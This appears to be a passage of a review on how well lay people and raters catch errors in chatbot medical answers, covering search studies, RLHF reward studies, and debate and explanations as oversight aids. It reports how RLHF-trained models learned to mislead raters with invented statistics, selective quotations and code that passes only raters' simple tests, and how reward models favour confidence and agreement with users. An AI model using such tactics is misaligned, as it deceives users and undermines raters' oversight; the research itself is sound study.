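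*Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with older adults in China. Participants who saw screenshots of a chatbot with several safety cues were more inclined to verify its answers than those who saw it without them, and found it no harder to understand. Because participants saw the cues together, it is unclear which one was responsible. Like Knor and colleagues, the researchers measured intentions, and people who intend to check an answer may not do so.

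### When searching makes things worse

People who do look an answer up may be no better off. In the browser records, the number of ordinary websites participants visited was not linked to whether they answered correctly. This was partly because Yazan and colleagues had picked wrong answers that searchers were likely to come across. Someone who looked up the mirror question could easily find a page that gave the wrong answer, elephants. Participants said they mainly looked for agreement between sources, and one page that agreed with the chatbot may have been enough to satisfy them.

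Yazan and colleagues suggest a second AI as an alternative way to check, but the evidence that this helps is limited. People who generally used more AI sources answered more questions correctly than people who used fewer, yet the same person was no more accurate on the questions where they used more than usual. Some other difference between these people, such as skill with the tools, could explain the result. Two chatbots that learned from the same mistaken web pages may also make the same mistake.

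The best-known evidence against searching comes from studies of news. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran a series of experiments comparing people encouraged to search online before judging recent articles with people who did not search. According to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, one experiment had 3,006 participants, and those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true. This is a relative increase, so if 30 of every 100 readers would have believed a false story without searching, about 36 would believe it after searching.

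Aslett and colleagues report that the increase in belief in false stories was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality results. Searching also raised belief in true stories from low-quality sources, so part of the effect seems to be greater leniency. But it did not consistently raise belief in true stories from mainstream outlets. Searching could therefore make readers worse at telling mainstream news from falsehoods.

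Looking up a settled medical question is probably safer than checking a rumour about recent events, which reliable sources may not have covered yet. Eysenbach and Köhler's participants, for example, mostly found sound answers. Searching is riskier for a fringe remedy or a newly promoted treatment, because the people selling it may have written most of the pages about it.

A small experiment on Alzheimer's disease suggests that even good search results can mislead. Huang and Hong, in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, asked 15 people in their twenties to judge ChatGPT's answers to 30 true-or-false questions about the disease. Twenty-eight answers were right, and the researchers had deliberately made the other two wrong. Participants first saw only ChatGPT's answers, then judged them again beside ten Google results, which they could open.

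| | ChatGPT's answer only | With Google results |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 73% |
| Discernment | 20 points | 4 points |
| Average time per answer | 38.7 seconds | 82.0 seconds |

The discernment figures are calculated from Huang and Hong's counts of the right answers participants did not accept and the wrong answers they did. A count of correct judgements alone would not show the fall in discernment, because nearly all the answers were right and participants accepted more of the right ones.

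The fall itself is uncertain because it is based on two wrong answers, and the rise in accepting them just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Participants also always saw the search results second, so some of the extra acceptance could have come from seeing the same statements again, as in the experiments on repetition.

How people searched seems to have mattered. Those who opened more links tended to have a larger share of correct answers among the ones they accepted (a correlation of 0.53), while those who only skimmed the results were more likely to accept wrong ones. With 15 people, a correlation of that size is barely significant, and it may only reflect that more careful people open more links. Careful checking also takes time. At the speeds in the table, one rater would need about 23 hours to judge 1,000 answers with search results, compared with 11 hours without them.

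## Training a model on approval from people who miss errors

A rater who approves a wrong answer affects more people than a patient who believes one, because RLHF trains the model to give similar answers to every later user.

### Three rewards

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three things that could each count as the model's reward:

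- True correctness is what the developer wants. Establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, which costs too much to do for every answer.
- Human approval is what raters give in the time they have.
- The reward model's estimate of approval stands in for the raters, and is the only one of the three that acts on the language model during training.

A reward model can predict raters' approval inaccurately, and the language model may then learn tricks, such as padding, that raters would immediately reject. When the raters themselves misjudge answers, the reward model learns their mistakes, and a developer who reads a few answers to check on progress may make the same ones.

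Suppose a patient asks whether leftover antibiotics will help a sore throat. A right answer tends to come with conditions, such as "Probably not, since viruses cause most sore throats, but a doctor may want to test for bacteria." A wrong answer can be as simple as "Yes." In this invented example, raters' approval rate is 5 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and 25 points higher for confident answers than for hesitant ones.

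| Answer | Approved by raters | Share of answers before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Right and hesitant | 55% | 50% | 13% |
| Wrong and confident | 75% | 30% | 55% |
| Wrong and hesitant | 50% | 10% | 2% |

The last column assumes that the reward model has learned the approval rates exactly and uses them as its scores. Training with a penalty for moving away from the starting point then leads towards:

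New share = old share × e^(r ÷ β) ÷ total

Here r is the score, β is the strength of the penalty (0.1 in the table), and the total makes the shares add up to 100%. Average approval rises from 63% to 74%, while the share of right answers falls from 60% to 43%. Accuracy falls because the model learns to give confident answers more often, and most of its confident answers were wrong before training.

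With a much weaker penalty, the model would give the confident right answer almost every time, because that answer scores highest. But this requires the reward model to detect a five-point difference from noisy ratings. If raters approved confident answers equally whether they were right or wrong, no amount of training on their approval would change the model's starting ratio of one right confident answer to three wrong ones.

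### Raters before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real raters. Their experiment is now dated, since the two language models had only about seven billion parameters each.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it at an ordinary speed would take about 15 minutes. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and check with tests they wrote themselves. Raters in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts.

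The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from users' comparisons of two models' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, the researchers had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

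| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's correctness barely improved. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a difference in question difficulty cannot explain the rise. The raters did not become less diligent either, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds, up from 540).

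Raters seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. With the general reward model, about 52% of answers were right before training and 50% after, according to a later re-analysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* At those rates, the wrong verdicts in the table imply that discernment fell from about 18 points to about 4. Greater leniency alone would have left the number of wrong verdicts about the same. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance.

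### How the trained models convinced people

The raters' explanations of their verdicts give some idea of what had changed. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and raters noticed. After training, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, and a rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained model also quoted real lines from the passage that seemed to support a wrong choice.

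Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it did this less often, so raters had fewer contradictions to catch, and its reasoning errors were subtler.

Training also made wrong programs harder for raters to catch. They often passed every test a rater thought to write, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one. In one case, a rater accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but rejected the untrained model's, which passed 58.3%. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, so raters gave up following the logic and relied on their tests.

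This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Training favoured answers that raters scored highly, and raters marked down answers with faults they could see, so the faults that remained were the ones they could not detect.

A control run supports this explanation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness, correctness rose and false acceptance increased much less. Approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the model learned to choose better answers but not to argue for them well, so raters often said they were unsure. Similarly, in the sore-throat example, a strong reward for correctness alone would remove the wrong answers but leave five in six of the right ones hesitant. Raters would approve 59% of the answers, down from 63%, even though every answer would be right.

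### What the reward models could not see

The reading results have a serious problem. Chandna and colleagues checked the code and found that neither reward model was given the passages. Each had only the question, the options and the argument, so it could not check the argument against the passage and could reward it only for sounding right.

The language model received little more text, because the training code cut each passage to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. In the re-run, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and then generate an argument for it.

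Chandna and colleagues repaired the version with the general reward model by giving both models the full passages, switching to the newer Llama 3.1, and having it reason before it answered. The model could now answer correctly and was rewarded for doing so, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

When the critics shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return. The missing text explains why the first model could not learn to answer correctly. The older model or its prompts may explain the rest of the original result, but the critics did not have the computing budget to find out. They also fixed only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human raters. They did not try to fix a milder fault in the programming task, where the code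 cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had left out the passage on purpose, to imitate raters who cannot check a long article for every answer. They had not prompted the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded deception. A table in their appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, though they never discuss the omission in the text.

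The critics are right that this procedure was not standard, although the original paper claimed it was, and the figures are a poor guide to how much RLHF usually misleads people. The critics still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

The reply is stronger for medicine. A lay rater judging a dose is much like a reward model without the passage, because neither has anything to check the answer against. But a current chatbot has usually learned the relevant medical facts, while the original reading model seldom saw enough to know the answer. Neither team tested the closest imitation of lay medical rating, which would be a model that sees the whole passage, trained by a reward model that does not.

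### Confident wording and missed errors

The sore-throat example assumed that raters favour confident answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by giving language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. The tasks were how-to questions, product descriptions and summaries of news articles. Paid online raters, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked errors. The researchers then checked a sample themselves.

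| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. A developer who used these raters to compare the three styles would have ranked them backwards.

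The percentages in the researchers' column are consistent with only 48, 59 and 57 checked answers, too few to be sure that assertive answers contained more errors than cautious ones. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also knew what they expected to find. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large for sampling error to explain, and an instruction to look facts up did not close it.

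Assertive wording clearly made raters accept more answers. However, the published rates do not show which answers each group marked, so we cannot work out how much the wording reduced raters' ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones within each style.

Technical wording had much less influence. Raters found factual errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple language and 4.4% of those in complex language. Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying to readers in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, but it did not obviously hide errors here, though these raters, unlike those readers, were looking for errors.

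Part of the problem seems to be that raters form an overall impression first. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different question. Raters rightly marked these down for relevance, but they also marked them down for factual accuracy, which doesn't depend on the question. A favorable impression could presumably also make an inaccurate answer look accurate.

A separate group of raters gave each answer an overall score, and these scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Better answers may simply sound more assertive. However, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness faster than quality. The models also differed in other ways,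 which could explain the result.

### Length, lists and references

The effect of length on ratings is even better documented. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023, comparing answers to the same prompt and controlling for which model wrote them.

| Feature of the answer (one standard deviation more) | Change in rating |
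|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 points |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 points |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 points |
| Phrases of caution | +0.05 points |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 points |

Before they started, the same people had rated being "factual and informative" as one of the most important qualities in an AI's answers, at 88.7 out of 100. They also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. They may be partly right, because longer answers often contain more information and the survey question did not separate information from accuracy. These are also associations in existing data, so some other feature of the longer answers could explain their higher ratings.

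The caution result is a useful check on Hosking and colleagues' findings. An ordinary caveat doesn't seem to lower an answer's rating, so raters may object only when the whole answer sounds uncertain.

How much formatting matters depends on where the ratings come from. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that structured formatting was relevant far more often in general data from chatbot comparison sites (0.71 on a scale up to 1) than in the data Chen, Zheng and Zhu used (0.20), which focus on questions about values. Medical answers, with their lists of symptoms and steps, are probably closer to the general data. The table's small figure for lists and headings could therefore be too low for medicine.

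Results on references conflict. In *Search Arena* (2025), which collected votes on AI systems that search the web, users preferred answers with more citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people judging answers to research questions preferred a wider variety of citations but fewer in total. They also penalized answers whose citations in the text did not match the reference list. This sensible check needs no expertise, but an invented reference passes it if it appears in both places. Length again had a large effect, with a 21.4% difference in how often an answer won.

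### Reward models that exaggerate raters' habits

A reward model can turn a slight preference into a strong one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. In one illustration, they rewrote a plain sentence about exercise, blood pressure and weight to use the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

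People slightly disliked the exaggerated features on average (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model tended to favor responses that had them (+0.36). For jargon and vagueness, the reward models favored a different response from most human judges more than half the time.

The likely source is an imbalance in the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. They may have had good reasons for each choice, but a reward model that learns to favor the feature instead of those reasons will favor it everywhere. Careful raters would not prevent this, because a correlation between the feature and their choices is enough, even if they chose for other reasons.

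Reward models also penalize doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that led a public ranking at the time, on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions. They added an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When an answer is wrong, a reward model should score the version that expresses doubt higher, but all five scored the direct version higher. When only the right answer expressed doubt, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

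This penalty on expressions of doubt is close to the pattern in the sore-throat example, and it comes from the reward models, which steer training. Fein and colleagues partly corrected it by finding and removing a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to expressions of doubt. The penalty shrank in all five models, without a significant loss of general accuracy.

Correcting a reward model's bias towards long answers can go too far, however. The oldest of the five reward models scored long answers higher, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, scored short wrong answers above long right ones. We therefore cannot infer from people's preference for long answers whether a particular model's training favours long or short ones.

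The same repair did not fix a tendency to agree with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward models could answer correctly, the models favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The test did not involve patients, but patients often include a theory in their question. Someone who tells a chatbot that antibiotics cleared up their last cold, for example, has suggested a wrong answer.

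### Which parts carry over to medical answers

The general mechanism should apply to medical answers too, because it doesn't depend on the subject. If approval follows confidence or length more closely than correctness, training on approval will favour confidence or length. Penalising hesitation may do more harm in medicine than in most subjects, because the qualifications are often an essential part of the medical advice. For example, "It depends on what else you take" sounds evasive, but it may be the most important sentence in the answer.

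The size of the effect doesn't carry over to medicine. The reading raters had the passage and the programming raters could run the code, so they could have caught every error with enough time. More time doesn't help a lay rater check a medical answer unless they look it up, which suggests that lay medical raters would do worse. But training also has less room to make them worse. The reading raters accepted 41% to 47% of wrong answers before RLHF, while Shekar and colleagues' readers accepted 87% of GPT-3's inaccurate medical answers. In medicine, the bigger danger may be that training improves the writing without removing the errors.

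Invented evidence is the tactic most likely to transfer to medical answers. Readers could have checked each quotation against the passage, but in three minutes they often missed invented ones. Checking a medical citation is harder, because a lay rater would have to find the journal article, get access to it and understand it.

None of this work tests whether RLHF on lay ratings makes medical answers less accurate. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same medical questions, one on lay people's approval and the other on physicians' judgements of accuracy. Physicians would then grade the answers without knowing which copy wrote them, and new lay readers would say which answers they accepted. Comparing how many right and wrong answers the lay readers accepted from each copy would show whether training on lay approval had made readers more lenient or the errors harder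 to see.

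## Explanations, debate and practice as help for non-expert judges

Developers can also try to help raters find errors they would otherwise miss. AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their human supervisors. Some aids give raters new evidence, such as a passage from a reliable source. Others only give them more text, and a model that gets a dose wrong can usually explain the wrong dose as fluently as the right one.

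### Explanations that are right or wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared both kinds of help. They took 200 claims, half of them true, from a collection whose authors had based them on Wikipedia and tried to fool other people. Eighty paid online workers, in five groups of 16, judged 20 claims each. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw one of these:

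- ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search tool had picked out
- a short explanation from ChatGPT, with its verdict on the claim
- the paragraphs and the explanation together
- two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false

ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, worked from the same paragraphs, and its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

On average, the explanation helped as much as the paragraphs. People judged 74% of claims correctly with the explanation, 73% with the paragraphs and 59% unaided. The explanation was also quicker to use, at about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But these averages don't show how well people did when ChatGPT was wrong.

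| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Paragraphs and one explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 29 points |

Discernment here is how much more often people's judgements matched ChatGPT's verdict when the verdict was right than when it was wrong. It can be calculated from the other two columns, even for groups that never saw the verdict.

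People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help, and agreed with ChatGPT's wrong verdicts 65% of the time. Overall, discernment was higher with explanations than without them, but the explanations also made people more inclined to accept whatever ChatGPT concluded. Some participants wrote that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

People who saw through a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said that a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried was false, then gave facts that supported the claim. Raters can't rely on finding such contradictions, which became rarer in Wen and colleagues' experiment after the model was trained on human approval.

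Showing both sides changed the result because people could no longer simply adopt ChatGPT's conclusion and had to compare two arguments. In 42% of their written reasons, they said that one side was more convincing. In another 27%, both explanations supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the wrong one. A better model might not fail so obviously.

The comparison also cost some correct judgements, because ChatGPT could defend a falsehood convincingly. Joe Torre ranks fifth among baseball managers for games won, but the explanation supporting a false claim about him put him third, and some participants believed it. At the rates in the table, one explanation gives more correct judgements overall than two opposing ones whenever the model is right more than 60% of the time:

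0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) > 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p) when p > 0.6

Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor target for raters. If a model is right 95% of the time, a rater who approves every answer is also right 95% of the time but catches no errors.

Neither kind of explanation did significantly better than the Wikipedia paragraphs, which gave people evidence instead of an argument about it. The figures for wrong verdicts are rough because each person saw only about four. The claims were also general knowledge, not medicine, and a lay reader could misread a medical passage that was harder than a Wikipedia paragraph.

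### Written criticism and false alarms

A developer could show raters an answer with another model's critique of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a similar setup to label answers for training. The judge sees the problem, the proposed answer and a critic's argument.

The explanations against each claim in Si and colleagues' experiment were critiques of this kind, and they show how false alarms arise. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue that the claim was false even when it was true. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT objected that engineers had proposed other missions, and that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted the claim. A careful reader can dismiss both objections. A lay rater would find it much harder to dismiss an unfounded objection to a dose, such as a warning about the patient's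 kidneys.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 medical answers are wrong, and that a critic objects to 70 of the wrong answers and 180 of the 900 right ones. This means 72% of its 250 objections are false alarms. A rater who cannot assess the objections, and so rejects every answer the critic objects to, accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The resulting discernment of 50 points comes entirely from the critic, so the developer could get the same result without the rater.

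A rater adds nothing to a critique unless they can tell sound objections from false alarms. A critique can help with this if it points to something the rater can check, such as a line in a guideline or two doses in the same answer that don't agree. If it contains only the claim that a dose is wrong, the rater has to judge that claim as well as the dose.

### Debate before a judge without the source

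In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which answer is right. They hoped that exposing a falsehood would be easier than defending one, so that the person could judge correctly even on a question he or she could not have answered alone.

Early tests, which used human writers in place of AI systems, found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 writers argued for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of about 5,000 words, backing each argument with short extracts. 194 online workers then chose between the answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. Workers did better when they saw the extracts, but adding the arguments did not help.

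In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether adding rebuttals makes debate more helpful. They gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per decision. With only the story and extracts, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and otherwise abstained. When they also had the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not significant, and it disappeared when the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

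Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results with AI debaters and judges who never saw the story. Their debates worked like this:

1. The judge gets a question with two possible answers, one right and one temptingly wrong.
2. Two copies of the same model, both with the full story, each have to defend one of the answers.
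3. Both write a short argument at the same time, quoting the story where they can. A program compares each quotation with the text and marks it as verified if it matches exactly.
4. In two more rounds, each debater reads what the other has written and responds.
5. The judge reads the whole exchange and chooses an answer, with a confidence rating.

Other sessions used a single AI adviser, which had the story and the same quotation tool but argued for only one answer. That answer was wrong half the time, and the judge did not know when. People answered 60% of questions correctly with no help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate.

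The debate itself explains only part of the rise from 60% to 88%, because the judges also saw verified quotations from a story they had never read. The single adviser supplied quotations too, so the 10-point gap between 78% and 88% is a better estimate of what the second debater added.

Khan and colleagues also tested quotations and arguments separately, though only with language models as judges. These judges were less accurate without the quotations, and more accurate with the quotations alone than with both. This agrees with the early tests, in which extracts helped and arguments did not. Much of the benefit seems to come from the evidence, while the free text around it gives the wrong side a chance to mislead the judge.

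AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. A chatbot trained on approval is more like the single adviser, because no opponent contradicts it.

Human judges in the debates also had a fair idea of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident in their answers to 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were correct. A developer could send the remaining questions to an expert. In McIntosh and colleagues' study, the least knowledgeable people's confidence did not indicate whether they were right.

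Khan and colleagues, however, trained 30 people over several weeks and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and explained their decisions well, so their judges were not typical raters. The researchers limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because a debater could otherwise invent a different story to support its answer.

Verification is harder in medicine. In these experiments, the story alone determined the right answer, so a genuine quotation from it was good evidence. A program can confirm that a sentence appears on a clinic's website, but not that the clinic is right. A developer could restrict debaters to an approved set of guidelines, but experts would have to choose the guidelines, which would also have to cover the question. Each question in the experiments also came with one right answer, whereas a chatbot may produce two answers with different wrong doses,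 in which case even a perfect judge of the debate would approve an error.

### Debates about COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on true and false medical claims, including one about whether hydroxychloroquine reliably helps hospitalised COVID-19 patients. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, choosing ones whose wording didn't give away whether they were true.

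The judges were 68 Americans. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. They judged a claim, discussed it with either one AI adviser or two debaters over three rounds, and judged it again. The adviser was wrong about half the time.

| Judges | Correct before → after debate | Correct before → after a single adviser |
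|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Assuming half the claims were true, discernment rose from about 26 to 40 points with debate and fell from about 23 to 20 with a single adviser. Debate seems to have helped people tell true claims from false ones, not just accept more or fewer claims overall.

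Both groups improved by about seven points with debate, so prior beliefs made little difference to how much people gained from it. They also made little difference to how well people judged the claims beforehand. Someone can believe that masks work without knowing how a cloth mask compares with a surgical one.

When a single adviser argued against a judge who had been right, mainstream judges kept the right answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Perhaps sceptics were more used to resisting confident statements about COVID-19. However, in a statistical model, debate's advantage did not differ significantly by prior belief (p = 0.13), so the pattern may be due to chance.

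Judges could check less in this debate than in the one about stories. The debaters could cite web pages, but judges could not consult them. Rahman and colleagues also gave the side defending the false answer misleading pages to cite. Judges still improved, which suggests that hearing a rebuttal can help even without verified evidence.

But the comparison is seriously flawed because the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. The single-adviser sessions came first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 participants for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Judging by their initial accuracy, these judges knew little more about the claims beforehand, but they may have been harder to mislead. The improvement within the debate sessions, from 63.2% to 70.1%, doesn't depend on this comparison, though it too came from selected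 judges.

Rahman and colleagues also tested debate on climate claims, but only with language models as judges, so those results are not direct evidence about lay readers. Even the selected human judges were wrong about 30% of the COVID-19 claims after a debate. At about 11 minutes per session, judging 1,000 answers this way would take one person more than 180 hours.

### Debates with newer models

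A larger experiment avoided the selection problem by giving each person only one session. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people across several versions of the procedure. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. It had no source to quote from that the judge could not see. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

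Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant improvement. Talking to a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The result is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group. With groups this small, the debate group's 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing or the adviser group's 48.8%. Debate corrected some mistakes, but most of these judges would still have been poor raters.

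Pooling several people's verdicts after a debate, with more weight given to confident ones, worked better, raising group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. The weighted vote helped because confident judges were right more often, which may not be true for medical errors that no lay judge can see.

Surface features still affect judges' verdicts when both sides get to speak. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that tactics such as jargon and extra length shifted 369 people's verdicts on detective stories by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

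Debate seems most worth trying when debaters can quote a text that settles the question and the judge can trust the quotations, since judges did best in experiments with those conditions. Gains were smaller when judges had to rely on what the debaters told them, as lay people rating medical answers usually must. None of these experiments tested debate on the plausible errors that current chatbots make when answering patients.

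### Four weeks of practice with a chatbot

An aid would be cheaper if raters could learn from it and then work without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, tested whether people learn this way. Sixty-seven people in the United States and the UK completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed each item with a chatbot that could search the web, and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

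The chatbot raised people's accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points between the first session and week four.

Discernment fell almost entirely because people became worse at recognising fake news items. Their accuracy on real items hardly changed.

The study gives good evidence that people did not learn to spot fakes, but weaker evidence that using the chatbot made them worse at it. No group did the same sessions without the chatbot. The new items came at the end of a 40-minute session, when people may have been tired, and by the third session some may have been bored. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which was not significant.

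The chatbot was also more reliable than one in ordinary use would be, because Rani and colleagues had tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. It changed people's minds in 81% of the conversations where they had started with the wrong answer. An equally persuasive chatbot that was sometimes wrong could have led many people into errors, as the wrong explanations did in Si and colleagues' experiment.

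How the chatbot helped may matter. On fake items, asking guiding questions was correlated with better unaided accuracy at the start of sessions (a correlation of 0.46), while giving away the answer immediately was correlated with worse accuracy (−0.31). However, the researchers tested many such strategies, and people who were already good at spotting fakes may have had different conversations. Guiding questions would also help less with a plausible medical error, because a wrong dose lacks the kind of visible flaw, such as an odd shadow in a picture, that a person can learn to look for.

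### Feedback on the right answers

Practice might work better if raters learned after each judgement whether they had been right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments with questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. People answered the questions alone, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. The fifth discussion tested how much they now trusted it.

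When people saw the right answer after each discussion, the assistant with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and the one with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to distrust an assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations.

Even with feedback, people learned how far to trust a particular assistant rather than how to recognise its errors. The assistant's record had a similar effect when the assistant gave only a bare hint, such as "The correct answer is: A", so people did not need to understand its arguments to learn from its record. If a medical chatbot is right nine times out of ten, feedback on its record would mostly confirm that it deserves trust, and raters would still accept the one wrong answer.

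Teaching raters to find errors would require feedback on what was wrong and why. Showing them only the right answer may not help much. The online workers in Parrish and colleagues' one-round experiment learned after every question whether they had been right, but their accuracy rose by only about four percentage points between the first ten questions and the last ten. For medical answers, someone with medical knowledge would have to prepare the feedback, and raters could apply what they learned only to errors like those they had practised on.

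## Physicians and language models as replacement judges

When lay raters don't know enough to catch an error, a developer can hire physicians to judge the answers or try using another language model. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a public test of AI health answers, uses both. Physicians list what a good answer should contain, and a model judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) checks each answer against the list.

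### Medical knowledge written down as criteria

*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, reports that OpenAI made HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Physicians listed situations, a language model used these to write most of the conversations, and physicians wrote grading criteria for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

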